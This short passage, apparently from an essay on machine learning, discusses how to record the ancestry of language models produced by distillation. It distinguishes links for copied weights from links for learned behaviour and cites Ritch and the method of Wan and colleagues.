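Ritch concludes that the lineages of language models are not trees, and recommends comparing both weights and behaviour, as biologists study both genes and bodies. Within a single training run, ancestry does not have to be inferred, because the software can record each student's teacher when it starts the distillation. The record needs two kinds of link, one for copied weights and one for learned behaviour. With only the links for copied weights, a run of Wan and colleagues' method would look like several unrelated populations, each appearing without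 ancestors just as the previous one died out.
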